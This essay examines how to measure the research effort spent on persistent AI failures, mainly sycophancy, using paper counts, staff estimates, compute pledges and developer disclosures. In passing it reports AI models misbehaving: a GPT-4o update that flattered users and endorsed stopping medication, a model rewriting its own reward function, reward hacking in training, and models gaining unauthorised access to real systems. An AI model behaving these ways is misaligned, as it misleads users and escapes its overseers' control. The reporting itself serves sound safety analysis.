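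Some important papers are missing. Strauss and colleagues note that their data seem to omit OpenAI's 2022 paper on training language models to follow instructions with human feedback, which had about 13,000 citations. The data also include 92 papers with no abstract, which a search can find only by their titles.

A search can also overcount, because a paper can contain ordinary words like "persuasive" or "addictive" without being about an AI failure. Only 38% of the behavioral papers also passed the test for safety and reliability research, compared with 55% of the accuracy papers. If the language model classified them correctly, around eight of the 22 behavioral papers were about safety or reliability. The test may have been too strict, however, since a paper on sycophancy can easily contain none of the words in the first safety search.

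Publication counts also omit the size of each project. Fractional authorship divides a paper between institutions but doesn't measure how many people worked on it. A paper written entirely at Anthropic counts as one whether it had three authors or thirty, and whether it took a month or two years. Companies can put larger teams and far more computing power into a project than most university groups can, so the counts probably understate their effort relative to academic effort. An annual review of AI safety agendas avoids part of this problem by estimating the number of people working on each agenda.

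The choice of institutions also lowers the total. The count includes papers from Chinese developers, European universities and independent safety organisations only if a co-author works at one of the eleven institutions. This distorts the total effort on a failure more than its share of papers, because the missing institutions may divide their work among failures in roughly the same way as the eleven.

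### Papers that describe a failure without fixing it

All the omissions so far make effort look smaller than it is. Counting papers that only document a failure makes it look larger, and for sycophancy the effect may be large. Strauss and colleagues single out three sycophancy papers, all of which are examples. They summarise one as finding that models favour agreeable answers, probably because human feedback rewards such answers. Another found that users tend to prefer sycophantic answers and that more reinforcement learning can make some outcomes worse. Strauss and colleagues describe the third as treating sycophancy as one case of a model learning undesired behaviour from badly specified training goals.

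These papers help anyone who wants to fix sycophancy by pointing to a likely cause, but none of the three summaries mentions a remedy. If the rest of the behavioral papers are similar, far fewer than 22 published papers are about reducing these failures. The pattern seems to have continued since the data ended in March 2025. Conlon and Schwardmann's survey of models is one example.

A publication count gives a minimum for how much research companies did, but not for how much they did to fix a failure, because a company could have published several papers on sycophancy without trying to reduce it. To get a minimum for that effort, someone would first have to read the papers and remove those that test no remedy. This would be easy with 22 papers, and would give a useful minimum for published effort at these eleven institutions. It would take much longer with the whole literature on hallucination,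 and a language model would probably have to do some of the sorting, as in Durvasula and colleagues' count of trials.

A growing count is especially hard to interpret. Once a failure is well known, publishing another test or review of it becomes easier, so the number of papers can rise without any more work on remedies. Medical research shows that this can happen on a large scale. In AI, the same pattern would make a persistent failure look more intractable than it is, because the apparent effort would grow while the failure rate stayed the same.

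### General methods and particular failures

Delaney and colleagues collected 80 papers on safe AI development from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, dating from January 2022 to July 2024, and assigned each to the research approach that fitted it best. Their results show that publication counts depend heavily on where one draws the boundary of a failure class.

| Approach | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
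| Enhancing human feedback | 31 | 39% |
| Interpretability of a model's internal workings | 19 | 24% |
| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | 13% |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | 11% |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | 4% |
| Honest AI | 3 | 4% |
| Safety by design | 2 | 3% |
| Unlearning dangerous abilities | 2 | 3% |
| Deliberately built examples of misaligned models | 1 | 1% |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | 0% |
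| Controlling untrusted AIs | 0 | 0% |

Delaney and colleagues covered only technical research relevant to large-scale accidents and misuse, a narrower scope than Strauss and colleagues'. The two studies are not fully independent, because Strauss and colleagues reused Delaney and colleagues' data for Anthropic and OpenAI. Both found that companies publish a lot on alignment methods and much less on particular kinds of behaviour.

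Sycophancy has no category of its own here. The closest is "Honest AI", which has three papers and whose description mentions chatbots that tell users what they want to hear. The largest category, on better use of human feedback, is also relevant, because a method that helps people judge answers more accurately could reduce sycophancy even if the paper never mentions it. If we count only "Honest AI", at most 4% of the papers are about sycophancy. Including all the human feedback papers raises that limit to 43%.

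The low figure leaves out work that could well solve the problem. The high figure includes research whose main purpose was to make models more helpful, some of which may have made them more sycophantic. A reasonable estimate would count part of the work on general methods towards sycophancy, but there is no obvious way to choose how much. The same problem arises for hallucination and reward hacking, which better feedback might also reduce. Counting all the work on general methods towards each of these three failures would count it three times.

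Even a single paper can be hard to classify. Strauss and colleagues list a 2024 Anthropic paper, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, among their papers on sycophancy. Delaney and colleagues cite it as an example of power-seeking research, because one of the models it studied tried to rewrite its own reward function. It could equally count as a paper on reward hacking. The behavioral group has only six corporate papers, so moving one or two between classes changes the counts a lot.

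Delaney and colleagues try to correct for unpublished work by asking whether each approach improves a company's reputation, helps with regulation, or makes its products more useful. Better human feedback makes chatbots more helpful, so companies have a strong reason to work on it whether or not they publish. Research on power-seeking does less for current products and could limit what future ones can do, so a low paper count there is more likely to reflect low effort. This reasoning can suggest which counts are most misleading, but it can't be used to calculate how many researcher-years are missing.

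## What do headcounts, budgets and computing power show?

Headcounts convert easily into researcher-years and, unlike publication counts, include people whose work never becomes a paper. But public headcounts cover whole fields or research methods, and outsiders rarely know how many people at a company work on a particular failure.

### The size of the field

Stephen McAleese estimated in 2025 that technical AI safety had about 600 full-time equivalents, up from about 300 in his 2022 estimate. One full-time equivalent working for a year is a researcher-year. He estimated that another 500 full-time equivalents were in non-technical work such as policy and advocacy, up from 100.

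He found organisations through web searches and an AI research tool. For each one, he looked at the team page, LinkedIn and recent publications, then chose a number by intuition. His list has 70 technical organisations. The following breakdown totals the entries for those still active, rounded to the nearest ten.

| Category | Full-time equivalents |
|---|---|
| Miscellaneous technical research | 210 |
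| Interpretability | 120 |
| Evaluations | 100 |
| Safety of large language models | 80 |
| Safety of reinforcement learning | 30 |
| AI security | 20 |
| Everything else | 60 |

The first row includes one organisation that McAleese listed twice by mistake. He also put each organisation in a single category, so all 40 people he counted at Anthropic are under interpretability, even though Anthropic has published several papers on sycophancy.

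Most of the readers who objected thought the total was too low. One, who works at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, said it had about 18 technical staff, not 10. He also said that McAleese had counted people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations, which leaves out several Chinese groups and many academics who do similar work under another name. McAleese agreed with the first point. Another reader noticed that his figures for past years had gone up since 2022, and inferred that the 2025 figure might be too low by 50–100%. McAleese replied that the new list included more organisations, and that he had assumed each one had its present size from the year it was founded, which inflates the early years. The longer list probably also explains part of the apparent doubling since 2022.

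We would learn little about the effort spent on one class of failure even from an exact total headcount. If 1% of these 600 people had worked on sycophancy for three years, the effort would be 18 researcher-years, and if 10% had, it would be 180. With the earlier illustrative values, a failure that persisted through this work would have a 25% chance of being intractable in the first case and a 31% chance in the second. We can't use McAleese's list to judge which case is closer to the truth, because none of his categories corresponds to a specific failure.

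The field is also young. If it had always grown at McAleese's fitted rate of 21% a year, 600 people today would imply about 3,000 researcher-years over its whole history. If all of that effort had gone into a single failure without success, the same calculation would give a 45% chance that the failure is intractable. So the people on this list could not, by themselves, have produced strong evidence that several different failures are all intractable, unless the upper limit on realistic effort is much lower than the 100,000 researcher-years assumed here.

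### Staff per research agenda

The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, an annual survey by Arb Research, divides the field more finely, into about 70 research agendas, and estimates the number of staff on most of them. It covers the year to the end of November 2025.

According to the review's *Methodology*, the team collected over 3,000 links, used a language model to discard irrelevant ones, and then classified the rest by hand. The review includes about 700 of them. The team asked 50 technical researchers to check the parts they knew best. The team used only public information, and warns that its figures are therefore off by an unknown factor. It spent only about two hours on each entry. A member of AE Studio, a group the review covers, complained that it had listed the group's work under titles that didn't exist, although the links were correct. That error doesn't directly affect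 the staff estimates, but it suggests that some entries got little checking.

The agendas closest to the three failures that recur in language models are these.

| Failure class | Closest agendas | Estimated staff |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Character training and persona steering | No estimate |
| Sycophancy | "Other evals", including honesty, shutdown resistance and sycophancy | 20–50 |
| Hallucination | Data attribution, which traces a model's properties, such as factual errors, to its training data | 30–60 |
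| Hallucination | Lie and deception detectors | 10–50 |
| Reward hacking | Safety of reinforcement learning | 20–70 |
| Reward hacking | Mild optimisation, which aims for systems that settle for "good enough" | 10–50 |
| Reward hacking | Monitoring of a model's written reasoning | 10–100 |

None of these headcounts is an estimate for a single class of failure. People who work on data attribution also use it to study bias and misalignment. A detector for statements that a model believes to be false may miss a hallucination, since a model that is guessing may have no belief either way. The rows also can't be added up, because the same people can appear under several agendas in the review.

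The review defines an agenda by similar methods, similar aims, or a shared circle of researchers. In practice, most agendas are methods, so their staff are as hard to divide among failures as papers on general methods are. Persona steering, for example, could reduce sycophancy, excessive coldness and several other faults.

Evaluations are a partial exception, because the review lists separate evaluation agendas for deception (30–80 staff), scheming (30–60) and sandbagging (10–50), which means deliberately underperforming on a test. But these staff mostly measure failures, which isn't effort in the sense used here. Sycophancy doesn't have its own agenda even among the evaluations.

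The review's most important number for sycophancy may be its staff estimate for "iterative alignment", which means adjusting a model by optimising its outputs, though this number is not specific to any one failure. Arb Research puts the staff at more than 500 "in some sense", mostly in the post-training teams of AI companies. That is almost as many people as McAleese counted in the whole field. He counted only 15 at OpenAI, 30 at Google DeepMind and 40 at Anthropic, because he included only teams that work full-time on technical safety or interpretability.

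Most of the people who work on sycophancy in commercial chatbots are probably in these teams, but the teams also work on programming, instruction following and much else. If the 500 people spend 1% of their time on sycophancy, that is about 5 researcher-years a year, and at 20% it is about 100. The share of time affects the estimate far more than the exact size of the teams does, and companies don't usually publish it.

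The closest public figure for how many people work on sycophancy is the size of OpenAI's Model Behavior team, which had about 14 researchers in August 2025, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI reorganizes research team behind ChatGPT’s personality*. The team's work includes sycophancy, political bias and the company's position on AI consciousness, according to KnowTechie. If a third of the team's time went to sycophancy, which is a guess, that would be the equivalent of about 5 full-time researchers at one of the largest developers.

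That month OpenAI merged the team into the larger Post Training group. The merger may have given the researchers more influence over how OpenAI trains its models, or left them less time to work on sycophancy. Outsiders can no longer count these researchers separately from the rest of the group.

### Money and promised computing power

Budgets are harder to find than staff numbers. The Shallow Review names many funders but doesn't collate public funding figures. Even a known budget is hard to convert into researcher-years, because most of it may go to either salaries or computing power. A million dollars pays for four researcher-years at $250,000 each, but a few large experiments could also use it up.

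OpenAI made the best-known promise of computing power for safety research in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). It announced a new team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It said it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this problem over four years.

OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year later. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who all said that it never received close to 20%. OpenAI's leadership also routinely turned down the team's requests for extra processors between quarterly budgets. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker reported in April 2026 that the team had received only about 1–2%, on the oldest hardware. If that is right, an outsider who used the pledge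 to estimate the team's computing power would have overestimated it by a factor of 10 to 20.

Whether OpenAI broke the literal terms of the pledge is less clear. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team how the company would calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1–2% for three years and most of the total in the fourth. On the last reading, a share of 1–2% was still on schedule when OpenAI dissolved the team. OpenAI also said in the announcement that it expected other teams to contribute, so the promised quantity was never exactly the team's own allocation. OpenAI later told US senators that the commitment was to "AI safety", which is much broader than controlling superintelligent systems.

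OpenAI's pledge can't be used to estimate effort, because almost any level of spending for three years would have been compatible with it. Even if OpenAI had kept it in full, the computing power would have gone to a problem with future systems. Some of the research might have helped with sycophancy or reward hacking, for example by finding better ways to supervise a model's answers, but the pledge didn't set aside anything for either.

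A more useful disclosure would state how much computing power a company used, and on what. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) recommend that companies track how they distribute their computing power. They also suggest that governments collect these figures in confidence, perhaps as industry-wide totals, since companies may regard them as commercially sensitive. However, a total for all safety work would have the same limitation as McAleese's headcount, because judging the effort spent on one class of failure requires a figure for that class.

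### Reassigned staff

When a company reassigns staff, it gives up the work they would otherwise have done, so a reassignment is better evidence of priority than a pledge. However, outsiders usually learn of reassignments only from the company or from leaks.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. It also moved some researchers from pretraining and reinforcement learning to safeguards and security, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet set criteria before going back to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

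Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) covers this move alongside the steps Anthropic took after reporting in July that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. But the move began in April, as Fortune (2026) also notes, so Anthropic had made security a priority before those incidents became public. If the engineers stayed for two to three months, they contributed about 25 to 38 person-years, more than some of the Shallow Review's agendas get in a year.

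The engineers limited access to sensitive systems, blocked outbound internet traffic and replaced old infrastructure. Such measures can limit the damage a badly behaved model does without making it behave better, so this large effort doesn't count as 25 to 38 researcher-years on reward hacking or on any other fault in how models behave. The return criteria link a known amount of staff to a goal that most teams reached, which is close to observing a difficulty threshold directly. However, Anthropic didn't publish the criteria, so outsiders can't tell how demanding the goal was.

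The same post does describe work on reward hacking, and reports part of that effort as lost time. In February Anthropic threw away three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after seeing signs of reward hacking. In April it stopped all changes to its reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which models train, for about a month while it rebuilt the system. A headcount would not show either loss of time. Anthropic calls its investment substantial but gives no figure for the staff or computing power involved.

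A team's disappearance is harder to interpret. When OpenAI closed the Superalignment team, it moved the remaining 25 or so people to other jobs, where some may have continued similar research. By late 2025 OpenAI still had several safety teams, but Arb Research found "no named successor to Superalignment". Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports a later closure that affected seven people. That team's job was to promote OpenAI's mission of making sure advanced AI benefits everyone. Someone counting alignment researchers by team name could easily have included those seven, and then mistaken the closure for a cut in technical work.

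### When AI systems do the research

Even accurate headcounts are becoming less informative, because AI agents now do part of the work. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, such as writing code, running an experiment and analysing the result. Chan and colleagues cite a report that AI generates half of the new code at Google. Anthropic has also had Claude develop methods for reducing alignment failures in experiments.

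Suppose ten researchers work on a failure, and their agents do the work of forty more. The total effort equals that of 50 researchers. If the company then halves the team and triples the agents' output, the headcount falls to 5 while the effort rises to the equivalent of 125 researchers. An outsider who saw only the headcount would conclude that the company was losing interest.

Chan and colleagues propose measures that would reveal such a change. Besides headcount, they suggest tracking how researchers divide their time, how a company distributes its computing power, and the capital share of research spending, which is the share spent on things like computers rather than people. They recommend using several measures together because each has weaknesses. They also want companies to track whether AI speeds up safety research as much as capabilities research. Safety may benefit less because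 it is harder to measure whether a system has become safer.

For a single failure class, the natural replacements for headcount are agent-hours, experiments run and computing power used. Agent-hours are the closest equivalent to researcher-years, but an hour of a new model's work may be worth many hours of its predecessor's. Copies of the same model may also have similar ideas, so a thousand of them working on sycophancy could repeat each other's failed attempts, as ten companies working in secret might. Their total hours would then overstate how many approaches they had tried.

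Counting experiments avoids giving credit for idle time, but it treats a five-minute test of a new prompt the same as a full repetition of post-training. Computing power distinguishes between them, and companies already budget it. But one large training run that tests a single idea can use more computing power than hundreds of small experiments that test different ideas. A good record would include all three measures and say which methods the agents tried. To convert the record into researcher-years, someone would have to estimate how long skilled people would have taken to do the same work.

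More AI labour adds to the total effort, so a failure that persists despite it looks harder to fix. But better agents may make the failure easier to fix, as new tools made some of the Erdős problems easier to solve, and failed attempts by older agents would then be weaker evidence that it is intractable.

Human time will still matter as long as people have to check the results. By spring 2026 Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could vet them. Automated monitors flagged suspicious ones, but a person had to decide each case, and problems accumulated faster than staff could fix them. Some reviewers also dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training. More agents to find problems would not have helped much without more people or a better way to decide cases.

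## What do developers disclose about their own work? The case of sycophancy

Developers occasionally disclose how many staff or how much computing power they put into fixing a failure, and they describe some of what they did about it in system cards, blog posts and research papers. Some of these descriptions are much better evidence of effort than others. Withdrawing a product because of a failure is stronger evidence than mentioning the failure in a blog post, because the company gives up something it wanted.

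### From mentioning a failure to withdrawing a release

The table lists five things a developer can disclose about a failure, from the weakest evidence of effort to the strongest.

| Disclosure | What it adds as evidence of effort |
|---|---|
| Staff have discussed the failure | They know about it. Discussion costs almost nothing, so it is compatible with no work at all. |
| The developer measures it | Someone had to define the failure, build a test and run it. A developer can still measure a failure for years without trying to reduce it. |
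| It has a dedicated training objective | This is work on a remedy. The objective also competes with others for influence over the model, so the developer has probably accepted some loss elsewhere. |
| It has a release evaluation | A model that does badly needs more work before launch, even if staff would rather do something else. The pressure returns with every new model. |
| The developer delayed or withdrew a release because of it | The developer actually paid a price, where a release evaluation only commits it to paying one if a model fails. |

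A disclosure is informative if a developer that had done little work would be unlikely to make it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer's programme of work on sycophancy is equally likely to be large or small. If 90% of developers with large programmes and 80% of those with small ones have discussed sycophancy, learning that a developer has discussed it raises the chance that its programme is large only from 50% to 53%. If 80% of large programmes and 20% of small ones include a dedicated training objective, learning that a developer has one raises that chance from 50% to 80%.

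There are exceptions to this order. A release evaluation creates no work if the pass mark is so low that every model passes. A withdrawal shows that the company cared about the failure at the time, but it may take very little labour if an older version is ready to restore. Developers also don't have to follow the list in order, and OpenAI didn't do so with sycophancy.

### Early research

Developers have known about sycophancy since at least 2022, when Perez and colleagues reported that language models answered subjective questions in ways that flattered their users' stated views. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) noted that such tests were mostly proofs of concept, and tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta for the same behaviour.

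They found sycophancy in all five assistants. In one test, they asked a factual question and then replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. In another, the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, which lowered accuracy by up to 27%, with the largest drop in Meta's Llama 2. The assistants also gave warmer feedback on a poem or argument when the user claimed to like it, and repeated users' mistakes about who had written famous poems.

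Sharma and colleagues also looked for a cause in the human judgements that developers use in post-training. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of responses on 23 features, using an Anthropic dataset in which people had picked the better response in each pair. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of people's choices, although people also preferred truthful responses.

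The paper came close to testing a remedy. The researchers generated several responses to each question and kept the one that a preference model (a model trained to predict human judgements) scored highest. The preference model used to train Claude 2 picked more truthful responses when the prompt included a user explicitly asking for the truth. So by 2023, researchers at a leading developer had an easy way to select less sycophantic answers, at least in an experiment.

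Almost all of this early work measured or diagnosed sycophancy. Anthropic has since disclosed that it began evaluating Claude for sycophancy in 2022, before the first public release, so it was already measuring it when it released Claude 1.3.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects examples that users reported, including one in which ChatGPT endorsed a user's decision to stop taking medication.

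A week later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained what had gone wrong in training. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, and the relative weight of each affects how the model behaves. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, who sometimes favour agreeable answers. It also changed how the model used memory and fresh data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI had therefore been limiting sycophancy before the update, though apparently as a by-product of a general reward.

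In the same account, OpenAI is unusually frank about the review before launch. Its staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, said that they should not be sycophantic. It was also researching related problems such as emotional reliance. But nobody had asked the expert testers to look for sycophancy, and OpenAI had no "specific deployment evaluations tracking sycophancy". Some testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, because the other tests looked good and the users in a small trial liked it.

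At the time, the evaluations that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested for hallucination and deception, but used those results more to track progress than to block a launch. Sycophancy received less scrutiny than either, and had still not gone beyond discussion in OpenAI's release process more than two years after researchers had described it.

OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation) late on Sunday 27 April. The next day it began restoring the old version of the model, a rollback that took about 24 hours. The rollback was the strongest kind of disclosure in the table, and OpenAI reached it without a release evaluation or, as far as it has disclosed, a dedicated training objective. But it involved little work on sycophancy, because it only returned sycophancy to its level before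 the update.

Outsiders also saw part of the response without OpenAI's help. Users extracted the system prompt before and after the change, and the programmer Simon Willison compared the two versions. An instruction to match the user's "vibe" had been removed, and one to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery" had been added. Willison at first thought the deleted line had probably caused the sycophancy. OpenAI later said that it hadn't, and that the new prompt was a stopgap during the rollback. Outsiders may therefore misjudge the purpose of a mitigation even when they can read its exact text.

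OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and to treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a launch. In its first short statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it had also promised better training techniques and more user testing, but gave no figures for staff, money or time. Three months later, Georgetown Law observed that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged an independent check of them.

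Georgetown Law also links the episode to OpenAI's loss of safety staff over the previous year, including the closure of the Superalignment team. That team worked on future systems, so a reported cut in safety testing time seems more relevant. But more time would not have helped much without a test for sycophancy.

### Training against sycophancy

A week after Georgetown Law's brief, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) disclosed that OpenAI had scored the model's responses to typical conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training. Anthropic has since published results for its own models. The table shows the changes the two companies reported.

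| Date | Models compared | Test | Reported change in sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-5's fast model and the latest GPT-4o | Fixed set of messages | Score fell from 0.145 to 0.052, or 64% |
| August 2025 | The same | Early live traffic | Fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paid users |
| December 2025 | Claude 4.5 models and Opus 4.1 | Long simulated conversations | 70–85% lower |
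| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6 | Continuing real conversations about relationships | About half |

OpenAI compared GPT-5 with the GPT-4o version in use at the time, not the one it had withdrawn, so the improvement goes beyond undoing April's mistake. But OpenAI doesn't say whether it scored sycophancy the same way in training and in testing. If it did, GPT-5 may partly have learned to score well on that measure. The results from live traffic are somewhat reassuring because they come from real conversations, though OpenAI may have used a similar scorer there too.

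To produce the December figures, Anthropic had one Claude model play a user over dozens of exchanges and another grade the transcript. It also released a version of this tool, Petri, so that others could run the comparison.

Anthropic reported a much less flattering result in the same post. It gave its newer models the beginnings of real conversations in which an older Claude model may have been sycophantic, and checked whether they changed course. Opus 4.5 did so appropriately 10% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 16.5%, and Haiku 4.5 37%. These rates are hard to interpret because Anthropic did not select only conversations that had gone wrong, so some may have needed no correction. The differences between the models are more informative. Anthropic had trained Haiku 4.5 to push back more, then reduced this tendency in Opus 4.5 after finding that users could find it excessive.

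Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) measured sycophancy in actual use. Anthropic sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and used automated classifiers to find about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. In a typical case, Claude agreed that a user's partner was in the wrong after hearing only the user's side.

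Relationships made up 12% of the guidance conversations but about a third of the sycophantic ones, more than any other topic. Anthropic therefore chose to work on relationships first, even though sycophancy was more frequent in conversations about spirituality. It found that people pushed back against Claude in 21% of conversations about relationships, compared with an average of 15% elsewhere, and that Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without.

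Anthropic then wrote artificial conversations in which users pushed back in the same ways. Claude gave two responses to each, and another copy of Claude graded them against Anthropic's written description of how it should behave. To test the next model, Opus 4.7, Anthropic had it and Opus 4.6 continue real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic. Opus 4.7 was about half as sycophantic as Opus 4.6, and it also improved on other topics. The test was deliberately hard, so the result doesn't mean the 25% rate in ordinary use fell to 12.5%. Anthropic also warns that many other things changed between the two models, and it can't tell how much the new training data contributed.

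### How much of the persistence was neglect?

At OpenAI, much of the problem was probably neglect. Sycophancy was a known problem, but OpenAI had no release evaluation for it and apparently no training objective specific to it. Once OpenAI trained against it directly, the measured level fell by about two-thirds within roughly three months of the scandal. Even if the true improvement was half as large, such a fast improvement means that sycophancy had not persisted despite serious work to fix it.

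Anthropic had measured sycophancy for years and steadily refined its training against it, so neglect explains less of why sycophancy persisted in its models. But sycophancy about relationships fell when Anthropic aimed training data at it, which suggests that earlier, more general training had missed easy improvements. Anthropic has disclosed no similar work on spirituality. Some of the 38% sycophancy rate on that topic may also reflect disagreement about what a good answer is, since a model can't check a user's religious beliefs against evidence.

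Deliberate work has not removed the trade-off between reducing sycophancy and keeping a model warm. Anthropic knew how to make a model push back more, as Haiku 4.5 shows, but chose to give some of this up in Opus 4.5. Most of the models in *FIGS* showed a similar conflict between accuracy and warmth. OpenAI may have faced it too. In a forum comment on the launch of GPT-5, Adam Newgas wrote that OpenAI had reduced sycophancy and then received many complaints from users who wanted the old model back. He also thought that lower usage limits and weaker models caused much of the anger, so the complaints are poor evidence of how much people missed the flattery.

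Newer product features may also be making sycophancy worse. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models with 3,298 messages written to invite agreement. They counted agreement as inappropriate only when a good answer would have corrected or challenged the user. Adding a profile of the user just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. The users were invented and each test had a single reply, so the effect in real products could be larger or smaller. OpenAI reported in 2025 that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. If assistants remember more about their users each year, developers may have to keep working just to stop sycophancy from increasing.

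The same researchers question whether sycophancy persists simply because people reward it. In three datasets of human judgements, people preferred the more agreeable response only slightly more often than the less agreeable one. The margin was 10.6 percentage points in the Anthropic dataset that Sharma and colleagues had used, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where the public votes on responses, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which has annotators from five countries. Much of this preference was for responses that agreed with users who were right.

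An important exception was users' invalid claims about morals or relationships, for which the margin was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. OpenAI's thumbs-up ratings also came from ordinary users, so the signal it added in April 2025 may have had the same bias. The difference between the two datasets suggests that developers could reduce the pressure towards sycophancy by changing whose judgements they collect and what they ask, which would be fairly ordinary work and not obviously hard.

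AI judges, like human raters, can reward sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model using judges whose grading criteria either emphasised or played down values such as empathy and supportiveness. Emphasising these values increased inappropriate agreement by about 3 points. They had chosen values likely to have this effect, and among values picked at random, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it. Anthropic's training on relationship conversations also uses a model as judge, so its success may depend on how the judge's criteria balance kindness against candour.

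On this evidence, neglect caused almost all of the jump in sycophancy in April 2025 and much of the ordinary level before it. The rest is harder to fix, but not clearly intractable. Developers can reduce it, and seem to stop where reducing it further would make the model less pleasant to use.

### What the disclosures leave out

All the reductions in the table come from the developers' own tests. Conlon and Schwardmann's independent survey found no decline in sycophancy since 2024, although both companies reported large improvements over that period. These results don't strictly conflict, because the developers mostly tested for flattery and for giving way under pressure, while the survey measured how one-sided a model's advice was. Developers may have reduced the kinds of sycophancy they train against and test for much more than other kinds.

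In *Opus 4.8 Part 2*, the commentator thezvi says he thinks Anthropic clearly tried to address Opus 4.7's problems with honesty and sycophancy when it made the next model, but that in places it focused on the metric instead of what the metric was meant to measure. This is one reader's interpretation, but a published score can't rule it out.

Developers also choose what to publish each time. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for its August update, has sections on hallucination, jailbreaks and mental health, but none on sycophancy. It does include scores for emotional reliance, a related problem, which were slightly worse than the previous model's, though the difference was not statistically significant. OpenAI may well still test for sycophancy, but readers of that card can't tell whether the score of 0.052 from 2025 has gone up or down. Anthropic's December figures are relative scores,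 so they show that sycophancy fell by 70–85% but not how common it was. Anthropic lists sycophancy among the subjects of the alignment assessment in its system card for Opus 4.5, which confirms that it measures the failure at release, but not whether a bad result would delay a launch.

The timing of disclosures can mislead too. OpenAI published its most detailed account of sycophancy because of a scandal, and its training objective became public three months later. Someone relying on these documents would date OpenAI's effort from May 2025, although it had already begun related research. A company responding to a scandal also has a reason to emphasise how much it is now doing. Anthropic's study of personal guidance is better evidence in this respect, because the company volunteered high rates of sycophancy in conversations about relationships and spirituality, which nobody outside it could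 have measured.

The most serious gap is that developers rarely state how much work they did. OpenAI came closest in October 2025, when it reported in an addendum to the GPT-5 system card about users in distress that it had worked with more than 170 mental health experts and had reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65–80%. The experts' work would total less than one researcher-year if each contributed a day, and about 14 if each contributed a month. The count of experts also leaves out OpenAI's own staff, who presumably did most of the training. Neither company has given even a number like this for sycophancy.

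## Can a failure be heavily studied and still not get the work it needs?

Sycophancy persisted for years while at least one leading developer did little to remove it. Adversarial examples and hallucination have both persisted despite extensive research, but probably for different reasons. Researchers have proposed many defences against adversarial examples, and most have failed. Research on hallucination may have barely addressed one of its main causes.

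### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model err. In the best-known case, the model sorts pictures into classes such as "frog" or "truck", and the change is too small for a person to notice. Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, kept a public list of papers on the subject. In a reading guide last updated in November 2019, he put the total at more than 1,000 (Carlini, 2018). According to Waseda University's *New pages*, the list had 13,697 entries when updates stopped in September 2025. A research group at Waseda has continued it with an automatic classifier, which had found another 2,806 papers by 1 September 2026, bringing the total to about 16,500.

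Progress has been much slower. The RobustBench leaderboard ranks defences by *robust accuracy*, the share of test pictures that a classifier still labels correctly under a standard set of attacks. Its best-known ranking uses small pictures in ten classes and limits how much an attack may change each pixel. CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness*, a partial copy of that ranking, gives 66.1% for a leading defence from 2021. Carlini used a fuller copy, with entries up to 2024, in a test question for language models. The best defence in that copy dates from 2023 and scores 71.07%. CodeSOTA's copy, dated 2026, also has this defence on top but lists only three models, so the current record may be a few points higher.

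The 2023 classifier gets 93.27% of unaltered pictures right, so the attacks raise its error rate from about 7% to 29%. Its training included an extra 50 million synthetic images.

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues observed in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that other researchers quickly show most proposed defences to be incorrect. The number of papers is therefore a poor measure of progress, but it is no worse as a measure of effort, because a broken defence still counts as an attempt. These failures are public, since researchers publish both the defences and the attacks that defeat them. RobustBench also invites attacks designed for a particular defence, so that a model can't keep a high score merely by resisting the standard attacks.

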